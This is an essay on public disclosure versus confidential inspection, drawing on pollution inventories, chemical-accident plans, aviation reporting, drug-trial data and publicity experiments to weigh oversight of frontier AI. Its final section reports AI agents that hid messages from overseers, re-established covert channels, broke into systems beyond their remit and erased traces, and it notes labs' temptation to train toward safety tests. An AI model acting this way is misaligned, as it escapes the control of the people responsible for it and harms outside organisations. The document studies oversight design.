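Changes in estimating methods sometimes raised reported emissions rather than lowering them. When the paper industry adopted new methods for 1994, some mills reported releasing ten times as much methanol into the air as before. The decline in reported emissions was therefore probably partly real, but the reports alone don't show how much. Readings from the EPA's air monitors have not always fallen as far as companies' reported emissions.

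Statisticians can also look for invented figures by checking first digits. In many genuine data sets, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern called Benford's law that people who make up numbers often fail to reproduce. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied this test to companies' reports on lead emissions. The reports seem to have become more accurate, as the title indicates, though figures can pass the test and still be wrong.

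*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, argues that people have overestimated how much the Toxics Release Inventory cut toxic releases. It argues that they have also underestimated ordinary regulation of other pollutants, which cut toxic releases as a side effect. The study suggests that the inventory worked mainly because state and local governments used the figures. If so, publication helped most where regulators read the figures.

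Data on factories' pollution had been public for years, but comparing factories took reporters and campaigners months. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their postcode and see the polluters nearby, which had cost about $450,000 to build. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned his members that they would have to cut pollution further.

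Publishing data does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. Reporters at ProPublica once found figures on the EPA's website that seemed to show dangerous, cancer-causing air in Portland. The figures had prompted no public outcry or enforcement. When the reporters investigated, they discovered that "none of it was true". A company had made an error in its own report, and it was corrected only because people looked beyond the database.

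The inventory is still running, and 21,669 facilities reported to the EPA for 2023. Reported releases have fallen by 54% over 25 years while the economy has grown by 75%, according to the EPA (2025). But they rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, Borst (2025) reported for E&E News.

An inventory for AI would need something to count. Pounds were a poor measure of danger even for chemicals, because a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen. Executives mostly wanted to get their company off the list of top polluters, so they chose quick fixes that reduced the total, and could switch to toxic chemicals they didn't have to report. AI companies that had to publish their scores on a fixed set of safety tests would be similarly tempted to train for those tests. Counting incidents might work better if outsiders could check the definitions.

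### Worst-case scenarios in a supervised room

The inventory covers routine pollution. A separate 1990 law on accidents requires facilities with large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the EPA. Each plan includes a worst case, such as the rupture of the largest tank in weather that would keep the gas concentrated. The company must calculate how far the gas would travel and how many people live within that distance. Congress said the plans should be available to the public, and by 2000 about 15,000 facilities had filed them.

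The EPA considered putting the plans on the internet, but the FBI and other agencies objected that a terrorist anywhere in the world could search them, without leaving a record, for the American factory whose destruction would endanger the most people. According to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the EPA decided not to post the scenarios. Officials then worried that people could still demand the database under the freedom of information law, so Congress exempted it.

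U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-40* (1999) required the president to assess both the extra risk of terrorism from posting the scenarios online and the incentive that publication gives companies to prevent accidents, and then to write rules that took account of both. The Justice Department concluded that the terrorist threat was "both real and credible". Nobody had yet caused such a release on American soil, but twice in two years police had caught domestic groups plotting one.

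The resulting compromise restricts the form of the information more than its substance. Local officials may describe the possible consequences of an accident to residents in their own words, but may not hand out the relevant sections of the plan. A company may publish its own scenario. Nearly every facility had to hold a public meeting or post a summary by February 2000. Officials may not publish a national ranking of the most dangerous sites, which both attackers and campaigners would want.

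Anyone can read a full scenario at one of 55 federal reading rooms. Under the rules in EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors must show photo identification and may take notes but not copies. Each month they may see the scenarios for ten facilities anywhere in the country, plus any that could affect the area where they live or work. At ten a month, a researcher would need about 96 years to compare all 11,510 facilities registered in 2023.

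Few people use this right of access. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing, records 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. None of the state and local agencies the EPA contacted for an earlier filing could recall a single visit. The EPA attributes the low use partly to an unofficial website that publishes other parts of the plans. But the appointments, identity checks and ban on copying must also put people off, and a right used about once a month gives very little protection against a regulator's mistakes.

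A cleverer EPA tool lets residents enter an address online and learn whether it lies in the danger zone of any facility, without showing them the scenario. The government could answer some questions about AI in the same way, for example by confirming whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities without publishing the tests. But the public could not check the reasoning behind a yes-or-no answer.

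Public access has shrunk since April 2025, when the EPA took down its public data tool, which showed the less sensitive parts of risk management plans. The EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the tool as offline in July 2026. According to an EPA summary, the agency has proposed to rescind most of the public-information requirements it adopted in 2024 and to put only limited information in the tool. People can still use the reading rooms or file a request for other parts of the plans.

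Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, object to the rule on behalf of a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental data. They point out that the EPA relies on the Justice Department's assessment from 2000 and admits it knows of no new data linking publication to more crime or more deliberate releases. They calculate that the information requirements cost an average of $1,112 per facility per year. The restrictions may have helped prevent attacks, so the absence of attacks does not prove that publication is safe. But the tool the EPA removed had left out the most sensitive material, so the EPA needs a better reason for removing it than the one that justified restricting the scenarios.

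The same proposal would weaken outside inspection. The EPA (2026) suggests either abolishing the requirement for a third-party audit after an accident or limiting it to facilities that have two accidents in five years. It would also drop a two-year ban on auditors taking jobs with the company they audited. Such a job is the kind of reward that KPMG's informants hoped for. The agency says it has no data showing that third-party audits improve compliance, which is a fair point about chemical plants, though the narrower version would require the EPA to collect some.

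Publication after a delay suits frontier AI better than it suits chemicals. A chemical tank may stand in the same place for 40 years, and details of what would happen if it burst remain useful to an attacker throughout. A company can often repair a weakness in an AI model's safeguards within weeks, after which the details are much less dangerous. They stay dangerous if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Instructions for making a weapon also stay dangerous.

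### Aviation: forgiveness in exchange for a report

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB publishes the evidence and an explanation. It does not regulate airlines, so it can blame the FAA without blaming itself, as it did after the collision in Washington. The law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, which helps it to be frank. The NTSB withholds a few things, most notably cockpit sound recordings, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts.

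Pilots see mistakes every day that nearly cause accidents, but investigators study only the accidents that happen. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because its pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

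The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 but soon found that pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received about two million reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

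A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may telephone the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details from the report, and return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name without keeping a copy. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or another body that can fix it. They also put many of the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search.

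The pilot gets some protection in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence as long as the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident and not on purpose;
- did not commit a crime or have an accident, and was competent to fly;
- has not been found in violation in the previous five years;
- sent the report to NASA within ten days.

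Without these limits, the amnesty would protect reckless pilots. The protection gives people a selfish reason to file, so the system does not depend on unusual honesty. The early failure of the FAA's own programme suggests that it mattered who received the reports. But aviation changed in many other ways as NASA's system grew, and nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented.

Confidential reports cover only what people notice and choose to mention, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how common a danger is. Near Washington's airport, NASA's database of these reports contained only a tiny fraction of the close encounters in the FAA's records. Anonymity also makes it hard to go back to the people involved. The reports are better for revealing that a problem exists and explaining how a competent person came to make the mistake.

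California's confidential reporting for AI only superficially resembles this system. Companies must file reports with the state, which publishes at most anonymised totals, whereas individuals report to NASA voluntarily and it publishes their accounts. An engineer who had carelessly given an AI agent access to the wrong computers would have little to gain by telling California, and her employer might well discourage it.

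The bargain would need some changes to work for AI. American aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots and dozens of airlines, so removing a name usually hides the person. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed account of an incident would often reveal which one was involved. AI engineers also have no licence that the government could agree not to suspend. Legislators could instead protect them from dismissal or from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements, and give the reports to a body that cannot fine their employer.

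### Medicines: what the full Tamiflu reports contained

In the 2000s governments spent heavily on the flu drug Tamiflu, made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Governments hoped the drug would keep people out of hospital, and much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials funded by Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in scientific journals.

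Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that paper too. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked the reviewers how they could vouch for eight trials they had not seen, and they had no good answer. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, asked the paper's authors for the data, and they referred him to Roche. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers refused to sign it, and Roche then sent extracts.

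The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports that companies prepare for regulators. These often run to hundreds or thousands of pages per trial and include the original plan, the methods and tables of every harmful event. A journal article on the same trial may fill ten pages. The European Medicines Agency released parts of some reports in 2011, after changing its policy, and Roche handed over the full set in 2013, after a long public campaign by the *British Medical Journal* and others.

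Cochrane published its new review in April 2014. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and its effect on pneumonia was uncertain because most of the trials had not confirmed the diagnosis properly. The drug also caused more nausea and vomiting. It reduced the chance of developing symptoms in people who took it as a precaution.

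One part of a government can fail to learn from another when the evidence is private. The FDA had seen much of the evidence on Tamiflu, and the American label said the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. But other public bodies, including the CDC, continued to cite the pooled paper. They might have been more cautious if the FDA had fully explained its doubts in public and published the trial reports behind them.

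Experts continued to disagree after publication. In 2015 researchers with indirect funding from Roche analysed the data on individual patients and found that Tamiflu shortened the illness by about a day and reduced hospital admissions. They concentrated on patients who had flu, whereas Cochrane counted everyone treated, because doctors often don't know which patients have it. A larger analysis by other researchers in 2023 again found no clear effect on admissions. Experts can now argue about which patients to count, which is much better than arguing about whether to believe a paper whose data nobody else has seen.

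European rules changed while the dispute was going on. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency decided to publish the clinical reports behind new medicines once it had ruled on them, after removing patients' identities and genuinely confidential commercial information. It suspended most of this work in 2018 because it didn't have enough staff to continue while Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It began to resume publication in 2023.

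The United States has been more hesitant. Companies must post summaries of many trial results in a public register, and the FDA publishes its own reviews of approved drugs. In 2018 the FDA asked companies to volunteer for a pilot in which it would publish the main parts of their study reports for up to nine drugs. Only one company took part, and the agency ended the pilot two years later. An AI regulator that depended on volunteers might also find few companies willing to take part.

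For decades the FDA also kept its refusals secret. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and the company decides what to tell investors and the public. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. In 11 cases the company had announced nothing, and in 13 its announcement gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching announcements did. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, and in September it promised to release new ones promptly.

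That comparison is probably the best guide to what a company would leave out of its summary of a confidential safety review. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 was more informative than most of those announcements, but it also left out the most worrying part of the private version.

Drug trials have two advantages that AI tests lack. First, a study report follows an international template, so a reader can see when something is missing, and the company has to write down how it will judge success before the trial begins. Second, the molecule stays the same. The new review appeared nearly five years after Dr Hayashi's question, and doctors were still prescribing the same Tamiflu. An equally thorough review of an AI model would probably appear after the company had replaced the model several times, though it could still expose a faulty testing method that the company was using on later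 models.

### Secrecy with a stated reason

In all four industries, officials with legal powers see more than the public does, but the public sees enough to question some of their conclusions. Officials usually have a specific reason for withholding information, such as that it might help an attacker, identify a patient or discourage a pilot from admitting a mistake. The White House cited one sensitive part as a reason to withhold its whole AI framework, which officials in these industries rarely do.

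Some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. Patient privacy has no end date, but a commercial secret about a drug loses most of its value when the patent expires. The rules for chemical plants are still based on an assessment of terrorism from before the 2001 attacks. An AI regulator could avoid relying on outdated reasons by setting an expiry date for each redaction, after which the company would have to justify it again or publish the text.

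Disclosure has survived best where a statute explicitly requires it. Congress required the Toxics Release Inventory, and companies still report to it after 40 years of lobbying and changes of government. The EPA's data tool and the Energy Department's database of orders depended more on officials' discretion, so officials could take down the tool and bypass the database without asking Congress. In frontier AI, California's law requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, but no law stopped the Commerce Department from deleting the details of its testing agreements in May 2026.

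## Does publicity make firms safer than inspection alone?

A law can keep information public for decades without making anyone safer. Economists have tested whether publicity changes how firms behave, mostly by studying ordinary hazards such as missing guardrails and dirty kitchens. None of their studies involves AI or compares publicity alone with inspection alone. In the best studies, an inspector or an automatic monitor had already found the problem, and the researchers measured what happened when more people learned about it.

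### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States with very few inspectors. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1% of the workplaces they oversaw. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told all its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Two regions were already doing this. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

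Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of inspection. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000. Both were inspected and owe a large fine, but the first is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties to just below it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at nearby workplaces in the same sector.

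In Johnson's 2017 draft, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points, because regional offices followed the rule loosely. Workplaces within 5 kilometres of a firm just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near a firm just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73% below the usual 2.4. By comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%. Neighbours in other sectors did not improve after a press release, and the effect disappeared when Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds.

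The paper's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That number depends heavily on which workplaces count as neighbours. The draft put it at "at least 40", counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres that OSHA later inspected. Johnson's 2022 slides describe gains up to 50 kilometres away, which probably explains much of the difference. The draft's calculation also counts the effect of an ordinary inspection only on the workplace inspected, although Johnson cites evidence that fines on polluting plants deter other plants in the same state. And OSHA can't issue a press release about violations until an inspector has found them, so the result is a good reason to publicise inspections but not to replace them.

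Johnson's draft also reports fewer serious accidents, meaning those in which a worker died or at least three went to hospital. Over three years, groups of workplaces near a firm just above the threshold had 0.13 fewer of these than the comparison groups, a drop of 47%. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for violations. Dividing it by 0.26 in the same way would imply that each press release prevented about 0.5 accidents per group, but the comparison groups averaged only about 0.28. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, though it may well be real.

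Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would react. Workplaces with and without unions improved, but only in areas where unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that coverage by local news outlets made the press releases more effective. Violations of the rules named in a release fell no more than violations of other rules, which counts against another explanation Johnson considered, that managers read the releases as a sign of what inspectors would look for next.

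### Public and private complaints in China

OSHA's press releases gave the public new information. In China, researchers tested the effect of publicity when the facts were already public and known to the regulator.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) studied 24,620 plants that produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Automatic monitors record each plant's pollution every hour, and provincial websites show the readings beside the legal limits. More than a third of the plants still broke a limit at least once in 2019. On the inspections the researchers joined, almost all the large plants had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Local regulators could see this in the data, and politicians were unofficially telling them not to hurt production.

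For eight months in 2020, volunteers complained about new violations at randomly chosen plants. For some plants, they complained privately by message, website or telephone. For others, they posted much the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. They made no complaints about a comparison group of plants.

| What happened after a violation | Share of plants | Chance of a violation on a given day | Sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions |
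|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint from the volunteers | About 1/7 | 0.94% | (comparison group) |
| Private complaint | About 5/7 | 0.71% | No clear change |
| Public complaint | About 1/7 | 0.36% | 12% lower |

Public complaints therefore cut violations by about 62% and private ones by about 24%, although neither gave the regulator new information. To find out why, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and their reply rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the promoted ones. They were also more than 60% more likely to show that they had visited the plant when the post was promoted. Ten likes is very little publicity, but local officials had told the researchers that public protests could end their careers.

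Other explanations did not fit as well. Threatening to tell higher officials had no measurable effect on regulators, and the posts did not prompt other citizens to complain. Regulators also did not seem to neglect other plants to make room for the extra attention. The researchers had exposed a larger share of plants to complaints in some cities than in others, and plants in the comparison group did no worse where that share was higher.

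This is the strongest evidence that publicity can succeed where a private approach to the same regulator does little, because the study covered many plants and assigned them at random. But it only covers regulators who knew about the violations and had reasons not to act, which is closer to capture than to honest error. A regulator who had sincerely misread the data might have replied to a Weibo post by repeating the mistake. Officials elsewhere may also fear bad publicity less than officials in China fear unrest.

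The volunteers needed expert help even with such simple data. The raw readings showed 12,596 violations during the experiment, but only 5,366 were real. The rest were false alarms, caused for example by monitors that kept running after a plant had stopped production. Twelve graduate students in environmental science checked every case before anyone complained. Without these checks, more than half of the complaints could have been false, and regulators might have learned to ignore the volunteers.

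### Audits and open meetings in Indonesia

The experiment most often cited in favor of inspection over public participation is Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, which studied theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a road with government money, typically about $8,800. To estimate how much went missing, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Olken also surveyed prices and wages, then compared the likely cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

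Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending fell from about 28% of the total to 19%. The threat of an audit appears to account for most of this drop, since the engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages audited twice did no better than those audited once.

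In other villages, Olken's team tried to involve more residents by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some of these villages it also added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40% and residents were more likely to discuss corruption openly, but missing spending barely changed on average. Invitations reduced theft from the wage budget, where villagers stood to lose their own pay, but not from materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. Each villager could leave the tedious checking of materials to somebody else. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from giving them mainly to their supporters.

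The auditors also read out their findings at an open village meeting, so this result is not a clear win for inspection alone. They rarely had evidence strong enough for a prosecution, and most of what they found was missing paperwork, so much of the punishment was probably embarrassment. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing spending there fell to about 6%. Olken compared credible inspection followed by publicity with public participation without expert inspection, and nobody in his experiment received a confidential audit.

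Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit may discourage citizens from monitoring. Dividing an old experiment into new groups makes it easier to find chance patterns, so this is weaker evidence than Olken's main result. If the finding is right, public disclosure may add less protection to strong inspection than their separate effects suggest.

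### The restaurant grades that may not have prevented illness

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display to customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. Scholars held up the scheme as a model of simple disclosure, and nearly 30 other jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading. Officials and commentators cited the reported fall in admissions in most of the adoption debates that later researchers could trace.

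Those researchers, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, describe their work in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They had wanted to build on the finding for a trial in Seattle. They collected many more years of data and noticed that Southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before grading began. The main source was apparently contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety practices. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

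Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak had largely spared. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern Californian counties, as if those had introduced grading in 1998, they found the same apparent effect. In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original comparison but accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues tested whether grading had made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too, which would hide its benefit, and found no sign that it had. Such a spillover also cannot explain why illness began to fall before the grades existed.

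The finding about illness should therefore carry little weight, but this does not show that grading failed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that even sounder methods could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital cases. They did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, which may be correct.

Grades also depend on the inspectors who award them. For *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho had studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. Inspectors in New York differed so much in their scoring that a restaurant's grade was an unreliable guide to its hygiene. Publishing such a grade passes the inspector's errors on to everyone who trusts it, and customers who see only an A in the window cannot detect them.

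### Old facts in new places

Two American studies suggest that where a firm publishes information matters, even when the information is already public. In July 2010, three months after the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the financial regulator to include their safety records in those reports. MSHA already published the records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Evidence from share prices and mutual-fund holdings suggested that investors had started to pay attention to the safety records.

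Drinking water is a useful case because most customers cannot switch suppliers. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on any violations of the safety rules, and larger suppliers had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts. They found that the requirement reduced total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. If customers could not leave, suppliers must have been responding to something else, perhaps complaints or local politics.

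Neither law applied to firms at random, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Large water suppliers, for example, might already have been improving faster than small ones. But the results agree with those from China, where posting a known violation on Weibo had a far greater effect than leaving it on an official website. They also help explain why the chemical-accident files in federal reading rooms probably put little pressure on anyone.

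### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Publicity seems to work when readers can understand the information, somebody has a motive to act on it, the firm has something to lose and a regulator can follow up. The studies did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear whether all four are necessary. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Understanding is the weakest of these. Wording matters even for restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%. A plain warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Yelp could write that warning because the city had already defined a low score. AI companies set their own thresholds for danger, and experts disagree about what many of the test results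 mean, so someone who reads that a model scored 43% on a hacking test can't tell whether to worry.

Broken promises are much easier to understand. A reader does not need to know how GPT-5.3-Codex works to follow the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released it without promised safeguards, but an expert still has to check whether the complaint is true. The Chinese volunteers divided the work in the same way, with specialists verifying a violation and others publicising it.

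People have mixed motives for scrutinizing AI companies. American workers had their own safety to protect, and Indonesian villagers watched their own wages. A catastrophe caused by AI might hurt almost anyone, so each person has only a small reason to read a long safety report and is strongly tempted to leave it to others, as the villagers did with checking gravel. Journalists, campaign groups and rival companies have better reasons to read it. So do the AI companies' own employees, who may matter most if Johnson is right about how shaming works. Few of them belong to unions, but skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions give other workers. But many employees own shares in their company and would lose money if a scandal slowed it down.

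Bad publicity can hurt AI companies, which compete for staff, customers and investors, and newspapers cover them far more closely than they cover a poultry plant. Publicity may also matter more where fines are small. OSHA's penalties were low by law, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties. But publicity about a model's dangerous abilities could have a weaker effect than publicity in other industries, or even the opposite effect. A report that a factory is dangerous only embarrasses its owner, while a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows customers that it is very capable. Publicity about weak safeguards or skipped tests has no such benefit for the company.

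Whether the fourth condition is met depends on where the company operates. In China the public could see the violations and the local regulator had the power to punish them. California has no state inspector to whom readers could report something alarming in a company's published documents. In Europe, few readers could notice if an inspector went easy on a company. The US federal government has the power to act, as Anthropic found in June, but keeps its review rules secret.

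### Deterrence is easier than discovery

Most of the improvement in these studies came from people doing things they already knew how to do. Plants switched their filters back on, and village officials bought the gravel they had charged for. Publicity should have a similar effect on an AI company that skips a promised test, publishes its results late or leaves a known weakness unfixed. Publicity is less likely to help with a danger that the company's own engineers don't know how to measure or prevent. Readers would then have to contribute ideas as well as pressure, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

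The experiments therefore do not test Kokotajlo's hope that outside experts will notice what an honest auditor has missed. The best support for it is still individual cases, such as the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels, which show that this can happen but not how often. There is much stronger evidence, mainly from the Chinese experiment, that publicity can overcome a regulator's reluctance to act. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors became more honest without anyone publishing their audits.

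The studies count frequent events, such as violations at thousands of plants, rather than rare catastrophes. Johnson's results became unreliable when he turned to serious accidents. Measuring the effect of publicity would be far harder for AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year and publicity halved it. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 82% without publicity and 90% with it. The most likely outcome is no catastrophe in both cases, so even a benefit this large would be almost impossible to detect by waiting.

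Researchers could study warning signs instead, such as how quickly companies fix reported weaknesses or whether they finish their tests before release. A regulator could help by randomly choosing which minor breaches to publicise at once and which some months later, then comparing how long companies take to fix them. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each would hear about what happened to the others, which would blur the comparison. Johnson had thousands of workplaces to compare, and he wanted to measure how the neighbours reacted. Even an improvement in the warning signs would not prove that companies were safer, because they can reduce common, visible faults and still miss the unusual one that causes a disaster.

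## How much should frontier AI developers publish, and who should check the rest?

Nobody can measure how a form of oversight affects rare catastrophes, so the people who design oversight for frontier AI argue mostly from incentives and past incidents. The most informative incident so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Both Hugging Face and the company responsible have investigated it, as have invited evaluators and outsiders who had no invitation. Comparing what each of them noticed is a rough way to test who needs access to which information.

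### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI had the earliest evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out the dates from a talk the company gave at a security conference. In May, AI agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and found that agents had compromised the store. It deleted their messages and cancelled the credentials involved, but within four days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI described the outage publicly a month later, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

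Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

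Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July may not have led to the attacker's identification, since OpenAI would probably have asked about the credentials anyway. But the announcement made it hard for either company to keep the attacker's identity secret.

The first public accounts were uneven. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July and ran to 23 pages in print. Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. A month later, METR's review put the number of agents that had attacked Hugging Face at about 700, when people had believed there were one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Only people with access to OpenAI's records could have produced that count so quickly.

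Even then the account was incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. On 13 May they had taken over two users' accounts and sent malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that this was part of the July attack. OpenAI said it had disclosed the events of 13 May in its August report and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), researchers replied that the probing seemed to go beyond what OpenAI's report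 described.

Other outsiders found more. OpenAI's staff reportedly did not realise that their agents were behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a repository of open-source software, until the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, exposed it. Reuters attributed this to two people familiar with the matter, according to 李's summary in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*. Then, on 25 September, a group of eight published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which used public information to document previously unreported behaviour, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work. The group also released its data, so others can check its conclusions.

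Outsiders could do this because the agents had left traces on public websites. Outsiders had no such traces of the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the public knows about mainly because OpenAI disclosed them. Even the public traces from May went unrecognised for months, and by then the break-in was over. Fifteen state attorneys general also acted late, when they asked OpenAI to preserve the evidence.

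### Publishing almost everything

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed total research transparency as part of Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Nearly all frontier research would become public straight away, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. Companies would keep their own data centres but do their research on special campuses, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure they logged everything.

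Each campus would sort its information into three stores:

- A closed store would hold the models' weights, the numbers inside a model as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human could look at it directly, not even an employee.
- An internal store would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning. People on the campus could read it.
- A public store would record everything that entered or left the campus, including every request for information.

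Anyone could request material from the internal store, or pay for an AI to search it and write a report. The material or report would then become part of the public record. Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models, much as the company's own researchers do. Ordinary customers would use finished models in separate data centres, where they would have more privacy.

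The plan would cap outgoing information at about one megabyte a second, mainly to make weights hard to steal, and would auction that capacity. At that speed, stealing a two-terabyte model file, for example, would take 23 days even if the thief had the whole connection. Theft would be slow and conspicuous, though still possible. One drawback of the auction is that a campaign group might have to outbid a company for the evidence it wanted, although it could read for free anything others had already bought.

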